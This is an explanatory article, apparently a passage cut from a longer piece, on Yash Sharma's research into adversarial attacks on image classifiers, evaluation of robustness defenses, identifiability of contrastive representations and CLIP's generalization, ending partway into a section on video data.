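# What Yash Sharma's research implies about robustness, generalization and AI reliability

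## Yash Sharma's research and the ideas needed to follow it

Yash Sharma is a machine-learning researcher who studies how image-recognition systems, and newer models that connect images with text, behave on inputs unlike their training data. Sharma's papers, nearly all co-authored, fall into three consecutive lines of work: attacks on classifiers, proofs about what neural networks learn, and measurements of how a training set's contents predict a model's accuracy.

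### Career and authorship

Sharma took bachelor's and master's degrees at the Cooper Union, a college in New York, and lists time at IBM Research, Borealis AI, Google Brain, Meta AI and Amazon, among other places. Sharma then did a doctorate in Germany, at the University of Tübingen and the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems, working in Matthias Bethge's lab. The supervisor was Wieland Brendel, who had joined the lab as a postdoctoral researcher, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen. Sharma passed the oral examination in September 2024, and the university published the thesis, *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice*, in 2025.

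From 2017 to 2020, Sharma and colleagues mainly studied how an attacker can alter an input so that a classifier gets it wrong, and whether the defenses of the time stopped attacks their designers hadn't anticipated. Between 2020 and 2023, they studied the conditions under which a network that learns without labels recovers the properties that generated its data. Since 2024, they have studied how far a model's success on supposedly new tasks depends on how often the relevant concepts occurred in its training data.

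Sharma chose to move away from research on attacks in graduate school instead of building on existing expertise, and explained the decision in a 2021 podcast interview with the AI company Imbue. Sharma also argued in the interview that academics can still make progress on formal problems that fit a small scale, even though they cannot match the computing power of Google or Facebook. Apart from that interview, the public record consists of research papers and a thesis, so readers have to infer what the work implies for the reliability of AI systems in use.

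In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it, while an asterisk marks people who contributed equally. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) introduced the "elastic-net" attack. Sharma, who did the work as an intern at IBM, shares first authorship with Pin-Yu Chen. Sharma is also one of three joint first authors on each of two theoretical papers, *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) and *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021).

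Sharma is the fourth of eight authors on *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), for which Vishaal Udandarao and Ameya Prabhu share first authorship. Sharma had a much larger part in the follow-up, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). According to its statement of contributions, Thaddäus Wiedemer and Sharma led the project together, Sharma collected the data with input from two colleagues, and both leaders did the final analysis. Sharma was also senior author on a 2023 paper about whether a model stays robust when engineers adapt it to a new task.

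Several computer scientists are named Yash Sharma. The bibliography dblp lists the Tübingen researcher's papers under *Yash Sharma 0001*, separate from those of five numbered namesakes in the United States, Russia, India and Japan. The entry lacks two later papers on Sharma's own list, including the 2023 paper on robustness, though it has a 2022 preprint of that paper under an earlier title.

### Training data, attacks and defenses

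An imaginary classifier that names the animal in a photograph is enough to introduce the ideas in this research. A computer represents a photograph as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. The classifier is a neural network, in effect a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, that turns the pixel values into a score for each animal on its list. It then labels the photograph with the highest-scoring animal. During training, engineers feed in photographs with known labels and gradually adjust the formula's numbers so that the right animal scores higher.

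The training photographs are a sample from a larger population, called the training distribution. Suppose it consists of daylight pictures taken by visitors to wildlife parks. Engineers usually test a classifier on pictures they held back from the same population, so a good result is evidence of how it will perform on more pictures of that sort. An input is out of distribution when it differs systematically from the training data, as an infrared picture from a night camera would. A lecturer on MIT OpenCourseWare mentions mundane causes such as snow on the ground in a new season, a manufacturer's update that changes a camera's sensor, and a rare category becoming common.

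Such changes cause failures partly because a network can learn a cue that works only in its training data. The Brendel Lab, the Tübingen group of Sharma's supervisor, calls this shortcut learning and regards it as the core reason for the failures. If nearly every camel in the training pictures stands on sand, the classifier may use sand to predict "camel" and do badly on a camel in a meadow. In a related point, Sharma told Imbue that people learn while their tasks and surroundings keep changing, whereas engineers train networks from scratch on independent samples from one fixed distribution.

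An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make a model get it wrong. Chen and colleagues altered a photograph of an ostrich in three ways, and a person would still see the same ostrich in each version. Inception-v3, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled them "safe", "shoe shop" and "vacuum". The researchers had picked those labels in advance, which makes the attack targeted. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label.

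In the basic method, an attacker with access to the network calculates whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the score of the wrong label, then shifts all the values slightly in the direction that increases it, and repeats. Each shift is tiny, but the effects add up because an image has many pixel values.

No classifier can withstand every alteration, since an attacker with complete freedom could replace the ostrich with a picture of a vacuum cleaner. Defenders therefore state a threat model, which specifies the alterations and attacker abilities a defense is meant to withstand. It might allow any change that moves no pixel value by more than 3 percent of its range. It also specifies whether the attacker knows the whole network, only its answers to submitted queries, or nothing. An attacker who knows nothing about the network can still build adversarial examples against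 a different one and hope that they transfer. A claim of robustness means little without these details. Under the 3 percent rule, changing a few pixels on the ostrich's neck to bright red is outside the threat model, even though any person would still see an ostrich.

Adversarial training is the defense that matters most for Sharma's early work. Engineers attack their own classifier while they train it. When it labels the altered picture of an ostrich "vacuum", they attach the correct label and train on that picture too. The altered pictures come from a particular attack under a particular threat model, so engineers can only learn whether the protection extends to other alterations by running further attacks.

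### Representations and latent factors

A representation is a list of numbers that a network computes from an input and then uses to make a prediction. For a photograph, the list might contain several hundred numbers. If the animal classifier has a good representation, photographs of two ostriches in different places produce similar lists, and the last step of the network can easily separate species.

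A photograph of an animal can be seen as the output of a process that turns a set of underlying properties, called latent factors, into pixels. These factors include the species, the animal's position in the frame, the angle of its body and the colour of the light. If z stands for the factors and f for the process, the picture is x = f(z). The network receives only x, and researchers hope that its representation contains z in a readable form. An identifiability proof shows that, under stated assumptions, learning recovers the true factors up to a known ambiguity, such as a change in their order or a rotation that mixes them together.

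Contrastive learning is a common way to learn representations without species labels. It trains a network to give related inputs similar representations and unrelated inputs dissimilar ones. For still images, von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the related inputs as two altered copies of one photograph, made by random cropping, flipping or colour distortion. The unrelated inputs are copies of other photographs. Without them, the network could meet its training objective by giving every picture the same representation.

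The usual training objective compares one picture with its true partner and with many unrelated pictures. If s₁ is the similarity to the partner, and s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on are the similarities to all the candidates, the quantity to make small is

loss = −log [ exp(s₁/τ) / (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + exp(s₃/τ) + …) ]

The fraction is the partner's share of the total, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. The temperature, τ, controls how large a difference in share results from a small difference in similarity. The formula contains no species labels, so what the network learns to keep or ignore depends on which pictures the engineers treat as related. For example, if the two copies often differ in colour, a representation that ignores colour makes them easier to match.

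### How CLIP labels an image

CLIP is a family of models that apply contrastive learning to pictures and their captions. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce representations of the same length so that a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement describes the training task as picking, from 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets, the one that accompanied a given image on the internet. This task doesn't require anyone to choose a list of categories, such as animals, beforehand.

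To turn the trained model into an animal classifier, a user proceeds as follows.

1. The user writes down the possible labels, say ostrich, emu and wormsnake, and puts each into a sentence such as "a photo of an ostrich".
2. The text encoder converts each sentence into a list of numbers.
3. The image encoder converts the photograph into a list of the same length.
4. The program computes the similarity between the photograph's list and each sentence's list. Suppose the results are 0.30 for the ostrich, 0.24 for the emu and 0.18 for the wormsnake.
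5. The program converts the similarities into shares with the same fraction as in the training objective. With a temperature of 0.02 the ostrich gets about 95 percent, the emu 5 percent and the wormsnake 0.2 percent, so the label is "ostrich".

The shares depend on which labels are on the list. CLIP would also label a photograph of a penguin as an ostrich, an emu or a wormsnake if the user offered no other options. OpenAI found a serious case of this problem with photographs of people. When the candidate labels included a few offensive ones such as "criminal" and "animal", CLIP assigned those labels to about 32 percent of people aged 20 or under. After the researchers added the label "child", the figure fell to about 9 percent. The wording of the sentences also affects the results, and Udandarao and colleagues tried both single phrasings and an average over 80 of them.

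This procedure is called zero-shot classification because the model performs the task without training examples labelled for it. In older computer vision research, the term had a stricter meaning and referred to recognizing kinds of object that were absent from training. For example, a system trained on images of horses and given a description of zebras as striped horses might recognize a zebra the first time it was shown one. CLIP, however, may well have had thousands of captioned zebras in its pretraining data, the large collection of image-caption pairs it was trained on before anyone chose a task. It also does worse on images when those data contain few similar ones. OpenAI reported that CLIP was 88 percent accurate on a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 99.75 percent for people.

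### Three ways to meet unfamiliar input

The animal classifier may receive an altered image, an image in which an underlying factor has changed, or an image with a concept or combination that was rare or missing in training. Each of Sharma's lines of research mainly concerns one of these cases.

An altered image may show a familiar scene, such as an ostrich in daylight in a wildlife park, that differs from the training pictures only by a faint pattern an attacker has computed. A classifier could be right on nearly every random disturbance of a picture and still be fooled, because the attacker searches for the rare one that makes it fail. In its notes on the interview with Sharma, Imbue wrote that these shifts do not occur naturally, and that it is an open question what they can teach about intelligence beyond their importance for security.

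A factor such as position, rotation or colour can change without anyone manipulating the pixels. For example, the ostrich may lie on its side, or stand at the edge of the frame under blue light. Whether a system copes depends partly on whether its representation separates species from these other factors, and whether it keeps them at all, since a system that must locate the animal needs its position. The proofs from 2020 to 2023 are about recovering such factors. They are less directly relevant to changed factors than the attack papers are to altered images, because a network might separate species from rotation perfectly on its training data and still do badly at an angle missing from that data.

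Udandarao and colleagues collected test pictures of things that seldom appear in web data, such as the wormsnake and a bird called the tropical kingbird. A picture can also be unusual because it combines familiar things in a new way, such as an ostrich beside a vacuum cleaner. Compositional generalization is the ability to handle such combinations correctly. Wiedemer and colleagues tested it on pictures whose objects had each appeared in the pretraining data but never all together.

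The last two categories overlap. A camel in snow is a changed factor if we treat the background as one property of the scene, but a new combination if we treat camels and snow as separate concepts. A researcher taking the first view measures whether the representation separates the animal from its background, while one taking the second measures how often camels and snow each appeared in the training data.

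## 2017 to 2020: attacks that showed how narrow a defense's protection can be

Sharma's early papers tested well-regarded defenses with input changes that their designers had not trained them to resist. Some changes exceeded the defense's stated limit and others stayed within it, which affects what each result proves. Whether a change exceeds the limit depends on how researchers measure its size.

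### Three measures of a change

Researchers usually list how much each pixel value has changed and compute one of three norms from the list.

- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of all the changes.
- The L2 norm squares the changes, adds the squares and takes the square root.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change.

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a convenient example. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 greyscale pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

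| Change to the image | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel changes by 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.3 | 235.2 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

The one-pixel change is more than three times as large as the change to every pixel when measured by L-infinity, but 235 times smaller when measured by L1. A threat model with an L-infinity limit of 0.3 includes the change to every pixel but excludes the one-pixel change.

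### The elastic-net attack

In 2017 the leading attacks kept either the L2 or the L-infinity norm small. The elastic-net attack of Chen and colleagues also penalizes the L1 norm. Given an original image x₀ and a wrong label t, it searches for an image x that minimizes

c · f(x, t) + β · ‖x − x₀‖₁ + ‖x − x₀‖₂²

while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. The misclassification loss, f, is the highest score among the other labels minus the score of t, so it falls as t pulls ahead. It stops falling once t leads by a chosen amount, called the confidence. Higher confidence helps an example transfer to other networks but requires larger changes. The numbers c and β set the weights of the misclassification loss and the L1 penalty. With β at zero, the method reduces to an earlier attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner.

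The two penalties treat faint changes differently. Under the squared L2 penalty, moving a pixel by 0.001 costs only a millionth, so an attack can leave faint changes all over the image almost for free. The L1 penalty charges the same rate per unit however small the change is. A pixel is therefore worth altering only if it does enough to promote the wrong label. The algorithm applies this rule in a shrinkage step, which it repeats throughout the search:

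1. It moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the misclassification loss and the squared penalty.
2. It resets any pixel that now differs from the original by β or less.
3. It moves every other pixel back toward its original value by β.

If β is 0.01, a pixel that has changed by 0.006 returns to its original value, while a change of 0.20 shrinks to 0.19. Most pixels never change by more than β, so the attack concentrates its changes on the few that influence the classifier most.

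### The test of Madry's digit classifier

Aleksander Madry's lab had trained an MNIST classifier to withstand projected gradient descent, which the lab considered the strongest attack of its kind. This attack makes small, repeated shifts, as the basic method does, but also pulls back any pixel that goes past the limit. The lab invited others to attack the model, as long as they changed no pixel by more than 0.3.

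Sharma and Chen (2017) dropped that rule in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*. They used 1,000 random test images to build adversarial examples against three undefended networks with the same architecture as Madry's, then checked whether the examples transferred to the defended model. The table gives results for untargeted attacks, with norms averaged over the successful examples.

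| Attack | Success rate | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| Carlini and Wagner, confidence 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
| Projected gradient descent | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

Projected gradient descent succeeded slightly more often than the elastic-net attack, but it needed about eight times as much total change. Its changes had an L1 norm of 270.5, an average change of 0.35 per pixel, while the elastic-net attack's had a norm of 34.3, equivalent to turning about 34 black pixels white. The elastic-net attack did better in the targeted tests, succeeding 98.5 percent of the time at confidence 50, compared with 68.5 percent for projected gradient descent.

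On average, all three attacks far exceeded the 0.3 limit, so the results do not contradict the lab's claim about changes within it, but they do cast doubt on whether the limit was sensible. Sharma and Chen argued that their examples looked much less distorted than those from projected gradient descent with a similar L-infinity norm. They also found that at 0.3, projected gradient descent left visible noise but rarely fooled the model. However, their evidence on appearance consists of example images, not measurements with human viewers.

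Sharma and Chen tried training with limits from 0.1 to 1.0, but raising the limit beyond 0.3 made training fail. At 0.3, the retrained model correctly classified 98.2 percent of ordinary images and 91.1 percent of attacked ones. At 0.4, both figures fell to 11.35 percent, about what guessing among ten digits would achieve, and no higher limit did better. From 0.5 upward, failure is unavoidable because an attacker can erase the digit by turning every pixel the same mid-grey. An L-infinity limit that permits a large change to a few pixels also permits a large change to all of them. Protection against sparse changes therefore needs a different norm, and Sharma and Chen suggested adding L1 or L2 to the training.

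### Smooth perturbations against ImageNet defenses

The next study, *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019), used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its untargeted attacks stayed within the limit set by a 2017 competition at the NeurIPS conference, which let attackers change each pixel by up to 16/255, about 6 percent of its range. Sharma and two colleagues had won a similar contest in 2018 by smoothing the perturbation while they computed it, and the 2019 study examined why smoothing helped. Smoothing might simply give the attack fewer possibilities to search, or smooth changes might have some special property.

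A low-frequency perturbation consists of broad lighter and darker patches, while a high-frequency one looks like fine grain. The discrete cosine transform rewrites a perturbation as a sum of waves, from very broad to very fine. The researchers used a mask to set the weights of unwanted waves to zero, converted the rest back into pixels, and computed each step of the attack through this mask. They compared four masks, which kept the lowest frequencies, the middle ones, the highest ones or a random selection. All four kept the same number of waves, 18.3 percent of the total in one setting. If a smaller search explained the results, the masks should have performed about equally well.

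The low-frequency mask beat the other three in every comparison. It usually beat the unrestricted attack too against defended models, but it didn't help against undefended ones. The ImageNet defenses were roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as an undefended network. The winning entry of 2017 placed a trained denoiser in front of an adversarially trained network, but low-frequency attacks succeeded equally often with and without the denoiser. Sharma and colleagues left open whether smooth perturbations are inherently harder to resist or whether adversarial training had just rarely generated them.

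The effect did not appear on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten categories. Against Madry's CIFAR-10 model, the attack's success rate fell from 54.6 percent with all frequencies to 26.5 percent with only the lowest 4 × 4. Sharma and his co-authors explain that such small pictures have a narrower range of frequencies than larger ones.

The low-frequency perturbations were also visible at 16/255, so one could object that the test was unfair to defenses meant to stop only changes that people can't see. Sharma and colleagues replied that the field had adopted such limits on the assumption that everything within them was invisible. Their images disproved that assumption, so they faulted the norm as a measure of visibility.

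The reply is convincing as a criticism of the norm. Together with the MNIST test, it shows that L-infinity can be wrong in both directions, since mild-looking changes measured as huge and visible ones as small. It does not show how well the defenses would handle low-frequency changes too faint to see, which would require a test at lower strengths. The objection also matters less in practice than it first seems, because the altered photograph of a standing woman still looked like one, and a reliable classifier should get it right whether or not a viewer could spot the alteration.

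### A margin for each image

Sharma also worked on a defense. Ordinary adversarial training uses one perturbation size for every image, although some images are much easier to push into the wrong category than others. In *MMA Training* (short for Max-Margin Adversarial), Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) replaced the fixed size with each image's margin, the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong.

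The algorithm attacks each image that the network classifies correctly, then searches along the direction of the attack for the point where the label changes. It trains the network to give the right answer at that point, which pushes the decision boundary further from the image. Once that distance reaches a preset maximum, the algorithm stops increasing it. If the network misclassifies an image to begin with, the algorithm trains on the unaltered image.

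Ding and colleagues also proved why training with one fixed perturbation size can fail. When that size is smaller than an image's margin, adversarial training raises a lower bound on the margin. When it is larger, training raises only an upper bound, so the margin itself may not grow. In one CIFAR-10 experiment using the L2 norm, 37.8 percent of sampled training images still had margins below 0.05 after fixed-size training, compared with 20.4 percent after Max-Margin training.

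The theory also suggests that the failed MNIST retraining at 0.4 may have been partly a problem with the training procedure. On CIFAR-10, training at a fixed limit of 24/255 produced a network that classified only 10.9 percent of ordinary images correctly. When the researchers raised the limit gradually from zero to the same value, accuracy on those images was 58.4 percent.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10, a Max-Margin model had a reported robust accuracy of 47.18 percent at an L-infinity limit of 8/255, compared with 46.47 percent for ordinary adversarial training at that size. Its advantage was larger at 16/255, where it scored 18.91 percent against 12.33 percent. TRADES, a rival method, scored higher at 8/255, with 52.92 percent. Max-Margin training adapts to the size of a change but not to its kind, because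 engineers must still choose a norm.

### Weak tests inside the threat model

The 47.18 percent figure did not hold up under stronger testing. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that needs no adjustment for each new defense. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that set their own step sizes and use different objectives. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth uses random search and needs only the model's output scores. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four.

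Under AutoAttack, the Max-Margin model's robust accuracy was 41.44 percent at the same limit of 8/255. Ding and colleagues had attacked every image 320 times, but always with projected gradient descent. Varying the attack mattered more than repeating it, as Croce and Hein's two versions of projected gradient descent showed. One left the model with 50.12 percent accuracy, while the other, which used a new objective and aimed at specific wrong labels, reduced it to 41.74 percent.

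The correction also put the Max-Margin model below Madry's older CIFAR-10 model, which scored 44.04 percent on the same test. The two models differ in more than their training method, so this comparison doesn't isolate the method's effect. The correction lowered the Max-Margin figure on MNIST only from 92.59 to 91.40 percent, and barely changed the one for L2 attacks on CIFAR-10.

Overestimates of this kind were common. Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy was lower than reported for 48 of the 49 models, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. One MNIST defense's robust accuracy fell from a reported 64.25 percent to zero.

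These models failed on changes that their own threat models allowed but earlier tests had not found. The elastic-net attack exposed a different problem, because its changes were outside the threat model. Madry's MNIST model kept 88.50 percent accuracy under AutoAttack within the 0.3 limit, close to the 89.62 percent originally reported, yet elastic-net examples beyond the limit had fooled it 94.5 percent of the time. Better testing can correct an inflated score, but even a perfect test within the limit would have missed the weakness that Sharma and Chen found.

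A mathematical proof can rule out undiscovered attacks within a limit. Croce and Hein's comparison included an MNIST model with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32 percent, and AutoAttack measured 93.96 percent. A better attack within the same limit could lower that measurement by at most 0.64 percentage points, but the proof doesn't cover attacks that exceed the limit.

### Protection against other perturbations since 2020

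More recent work confirms that robustness is often specific to the training attack, even when only the attack's size changes. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity changes of 1/255. It was 86.80 percent accurate under attacks of that size but only 20.50 percent accurate at 8/255, compared with 43.10 percent for a network trained at 8/255. They also designed a network that takes the expected attack size as an extra input, which scored 87.46 percent at 1/255 and 45.16 percent at 8/255. This design nearly removes the need for separate models, but someone has to supply the expected size.

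Changing the norm has a similar effect. In *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) started from a CIFAR-10 model trained only against L-infinity attacks. Its accuracy averaged 31.13 percent across L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks.

The natural response is to train against several kinds of perturbation together. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh studied this approach in 2019, and trade-offs between perturbation types have been a central difficulty ever since. When Wang and colleagues trained their model briefly on one attack type at a time, it lost more robustness to other types than it gained overall. They did much better by switching frequently among 21 types, with an algorithm that favoured whichever had recently brought the most overall benefit. Average accuracy on the three norms rose to 52.91 percent, and accuracy on unaltered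 images rose slightly too. Because the model had trained on all 21 types, the result does not show how well it would resist unfamiliar ones.

The conflict is sharper between pixel-level noise and changes of colour. *TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) compared defenses trained on both, using CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories. One defense kept 25.5 percent accuracy under an L-infinity attack but 2.9 percent under a colour attack. Another kept 4.7 percent under the L-infinity attack and 30.3 percent under the colour attack.

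Xie and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a linear approximation. A classifier must respond to some features of an image to tell categories apart. If training stops it from responding to colour, it must respond more strongly to the remaining features, so small pixel changes have more effect. They also found that norm-limited attacks concentrate at high frequencies and colour attacks at low ones, much as the 2019 study would suggest. Their defense uses this difference to send each image to a specialized part of the network. It reached 13.6 percent on the L-infinity attack and 37.4 percent on the colour attack, which is more balanced but still low.

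Results vary widely on perturbations that were absent from training. Xie and colleagues also tested PUAT, a defense trained on adversarial examples from a generative network but not on their colour attacks. On CIFAR-10, PUAT kept 54.3 percent accuracy under an L2 attack and 1.2 percent under one of the colour attacks.

A benchmark, *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), gives more grounds for optimism. It covers 1,440 combinations of dataset, pretrained network and training method, with every model trained against L-infinity attacks of 4/255. It tested the models on unaltered images, L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, and common corruptions such as blur and snow. The best overall pairing of network and training method averaged about 66 percent across the six datasets and five kinds of test. On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best models exceeded 80 percent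 on every kind of test. Only the L1 attacks, L2 attacks and corruptions were new to the models, and the benchmark did not include colour attacks like those that defeated PUAT.

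## 2020 to 2023: proofs of when a model recovers the factors behind its data

The attack papers tested the labels that classifiers gave. From 2020, Sharma and colleagues instead studied when the representations behind those labels contain the latent factors that generated an image. Knowing which factors a representation contains would help engineers predict which tasks it can support.

### Why data alone cannot reveal the factors

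Suppose two independent factors, an animal's horizontal position z₁ and its size z₂, generate a set of pictures. Each follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. Someone else could describe the same pictures with

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2,

which amounts to rotating the axes by 45 degrees. These new factors are also independent and Gaussian. A generator that undoes the rotation before drawing would produce the same pictures equally often, so no quantity of unlabelled pictures can show which description is right. Yet u₁ and u₂ each mix position with size. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call this an old problem in statistics and explain that non-Gaussian factors solve it for linear models.

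The problem is worse for nonlinear generators, which images need. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed how to combine any two variables into a new one that is independent of the first. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes the absurd consequence that, judging by independence alone, any observed variable, such as the brightness of one pixel, could be a true factor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that for any two or more independent factors, infinitely many alternative sets fit the data equally well, even though every alternative factor depends on every true one.

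A representation is disentangled if it keeps the factors separate. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods meant to learn such representations without labels. The random starting point and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method did, and they could not identify the good models without access to the true factors.

An identifiability proof therefore needs further assumptions about how the factors vary or how the generator combines them. Even with these assumptions, some ambiguity usually remains.

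- **Rotation:** the representation's numbers mix the factors, but a linear formula can recover each factor.
- **Permutation and sign flips:** each number corresponds to one factor, but in an unknown order and possibly with its direction reversed.
- **Invertible change within a block:** a group of numbers contains all the information about a group of factors and nothing else, but may mix them in any reversible way.

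### Learning from pairs of similar images

Zimmermann and colleagues showed that contrastive learning can get the missing information from its pairs of related images. Their main theorem assumes that the factors z form a point on a sphere, with all points equally likely, and that different factors always produce different images. It also assumes that the factors z̃ of a related image lie near z, with probability density proportional to exp(κ z·z̃). The dot product z·z̃ measures how similar the two are, and κ controls how close they tend to be. The proof has three steps, which use h(z) for the representation of the image that z generates.

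1. As the number of unrelated images grows, the contrastive loss approaches, apart from a constant, the cross-entropy between two distributions. One is the true distribution of partners. The other is the distribution implied by the model, which is proportional to exp(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ). Cross-entropy is lowest when the two agree.
2. If they agree, and the representations have a suitable length, then h(z)·h(z̃)/τ = κ z·z̃ for every pair. The encoder has preserved every similarity up to a constant factor.
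3. The only way to map a sphere while preserving all similarities is to rotate it, reflect it or do both, apart from a change of scale. The representation therefore contains the true factors up to such a transformation.

A circle is the simplest case. Suppose the only factor is the direction an ostrich faces, and related pictures show directions a few degrees apart. An encoder might squeeze the eastern half of the compass into a quarter of its circle and stretch the western half over the rest. Two pictures with directions 40 degrees apart would then be encoded 20 degrees apart in the east and 60 degrees apart in the west. The model would overestimate the chance that the two pictures are related in the east and underestimate it in the west, and both errors raise the loss.

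The loss reaches its minimum only when the encoder preserves the angle between every pair of directions. For directions of 0, 30 and 90 degrees, it might output 200, 230 and 290, or the mirror image, 200, 170 and 110. Training does not determine which direction counts as zero or whether angles increase clockwise or counterclockwise.

Zimmermann and colleagues also proved a version for factors that fill a box instead of a sphere. If the distribution of differences between partners depends on their L1 norm, the model recovers the factors up to order, sign and scale. The L2 norm would leave rotations ambiguous too, because it gives a diagonal step the same size as an equally long step along an axis, while the L1 norm gives the diagonal step a larger size.

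To test the theory, the researchers scrambled ten known factors with a random neural network and trained an encoder on the output. They measured R², the share of the factors' variation that a linear formula could recover from the representation. R² was 99.4 percent when the assumptions held and stayed above 98 percent when the factors or pairs followed various other distributions. But it fell drastically when the factors varied less overall than they did within a related pair, because related pairs then looked no more alike than unrelated ones.

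Common practice did less well in the tests on images. The team created 3DIdent, a set of 250,000 rendered pictures of a teapot with ten known factors, including position, rotation, colour and lighting. R² was 96.7 percent when the loss and the training pairs matched the theory. It fell to 65.7 percent with the usual contrastive loss, which forces the representation onto a sphere although these factors fill a box. It fell further, to 45.5 percent, when the researchers also made the pairs by ordinary image augmentation (cropping, recolouring and similar edits). Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that their findings hold even under severe violations of the assumptions, which is true of most of the artificial distributions they tried but much less so of the training method that engineers actually use.

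### What augmentation keeps and discards

Augmented pairs violate the theory partly because some factors never change between the two copies. Cropping or recolouring a photograph of an ostrich doesn't alter its species. von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore divided the factors into content, which is always the same in both copies, and style, which may change. Their theorem concerns an encoder g that minimizes

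average of ‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖₂² − H(g(x)),

where x and x̃ are the two copies and H is entropy, a measure of how widely the representations spread out. Contrastive learning approximates this objective when it uses many unrelated images.

The first term penalizes encoding style, because a representation that depended on style would sometimes differ between the two copies. The entropy term favors keeping all the content, since that spreads the representations out without making the two copies' representations differ. The representation that minimizes the loss contains all the content and no style, though the content factors may be mixed together in an invertible way. The theorem assumes an invertible generator, a representation with exactly as many numbers as there are content factors, and some chance for every style factor to change. Unlike many earlier results, it allows factors to depend on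 each other, as an animal's colour depends on its species.

The researchers tested common augmentations on Causal3DIdent, which extends 3DIdent to seven object classes and makes an object's position, rotation and hue depend on its class. The table shows how well they could predict each factor from the final representation. The object class column gives the share of correct predictions, where guessing would score about 0.14. The other columns give R², where 1 is perfect.

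| Augmentation | Object class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

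With small crops alone, the encoder learned the background hue perfectly and nothing useful about the object. Background hue is also the same in both copies, so the encoder could use it as a shortcut to match them. Adding colour distortion removed that shortcut, and object class could then be recovered almost perfectly. In theory, class should have counted as content in every case. When the researchers changed the factors themselves and rendered new images, instead of editing finished ones, class could always be recovered perfectly. They suggest that image edits introduce extra variation and change several factors together, which breaks the theorem's assumptions.

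In the doctoral thesis, Sharma concludes that common augmentations preserve object class but tend to discard position, hue and rotation, which is a problem for tasks such as locating an object. Suppose a wildlife park wants a camera to turn toward any ostrich in view. Its engineers take an encoder trained with crops and fit a small formula that predicts the bird's horizontal position from the representation. Half the ostriches stand a fifth of the way across the picture and half stand four-fifths of the way across. If the representation contains no information about position, the formula that minimizes squared error always predicts the middle, which is off by 30 percent of the picture's width for every bird. More labelled examples can't help, because the position can't be recovered from the formula's input. The same encoder could still get an excellent score on a test of species recognition.

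The table supports this warning most clearly for hue and for crops used alone. With large crops and colour distortion together, the R² for position was 0.59, so the typical error would be about 64 percent of the error from always guessing the average. Training with crops tends to remove position from the encoding, but colour distortion tends to preserve it, and position also depends on class in this dataset. An earlier layer of the same network retained more information about position, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.92 for the three coordinates. Engineers may therefore be able to use an earlier layer to recover a factor that the final layer has lost, but they have to test for the factor their task needs. Von Kügelgen and colleagues urge particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging, where the choice of augmentation determines what counts as style.

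### Small steps and sudden jumps in video

Sharma acknowledges in his thesis that contrastive learning can separate all the factors only if all of them vary between partners, and that ordinary augmentations don't meet this condition. Neighbouring video frames are a possible alternative. In *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Klindt, Schott and colleagues (2020) measured more than 300,000 changes in the position and size of objects in real videos. The changes were sparse, meaning that most were tiny and a few were large.

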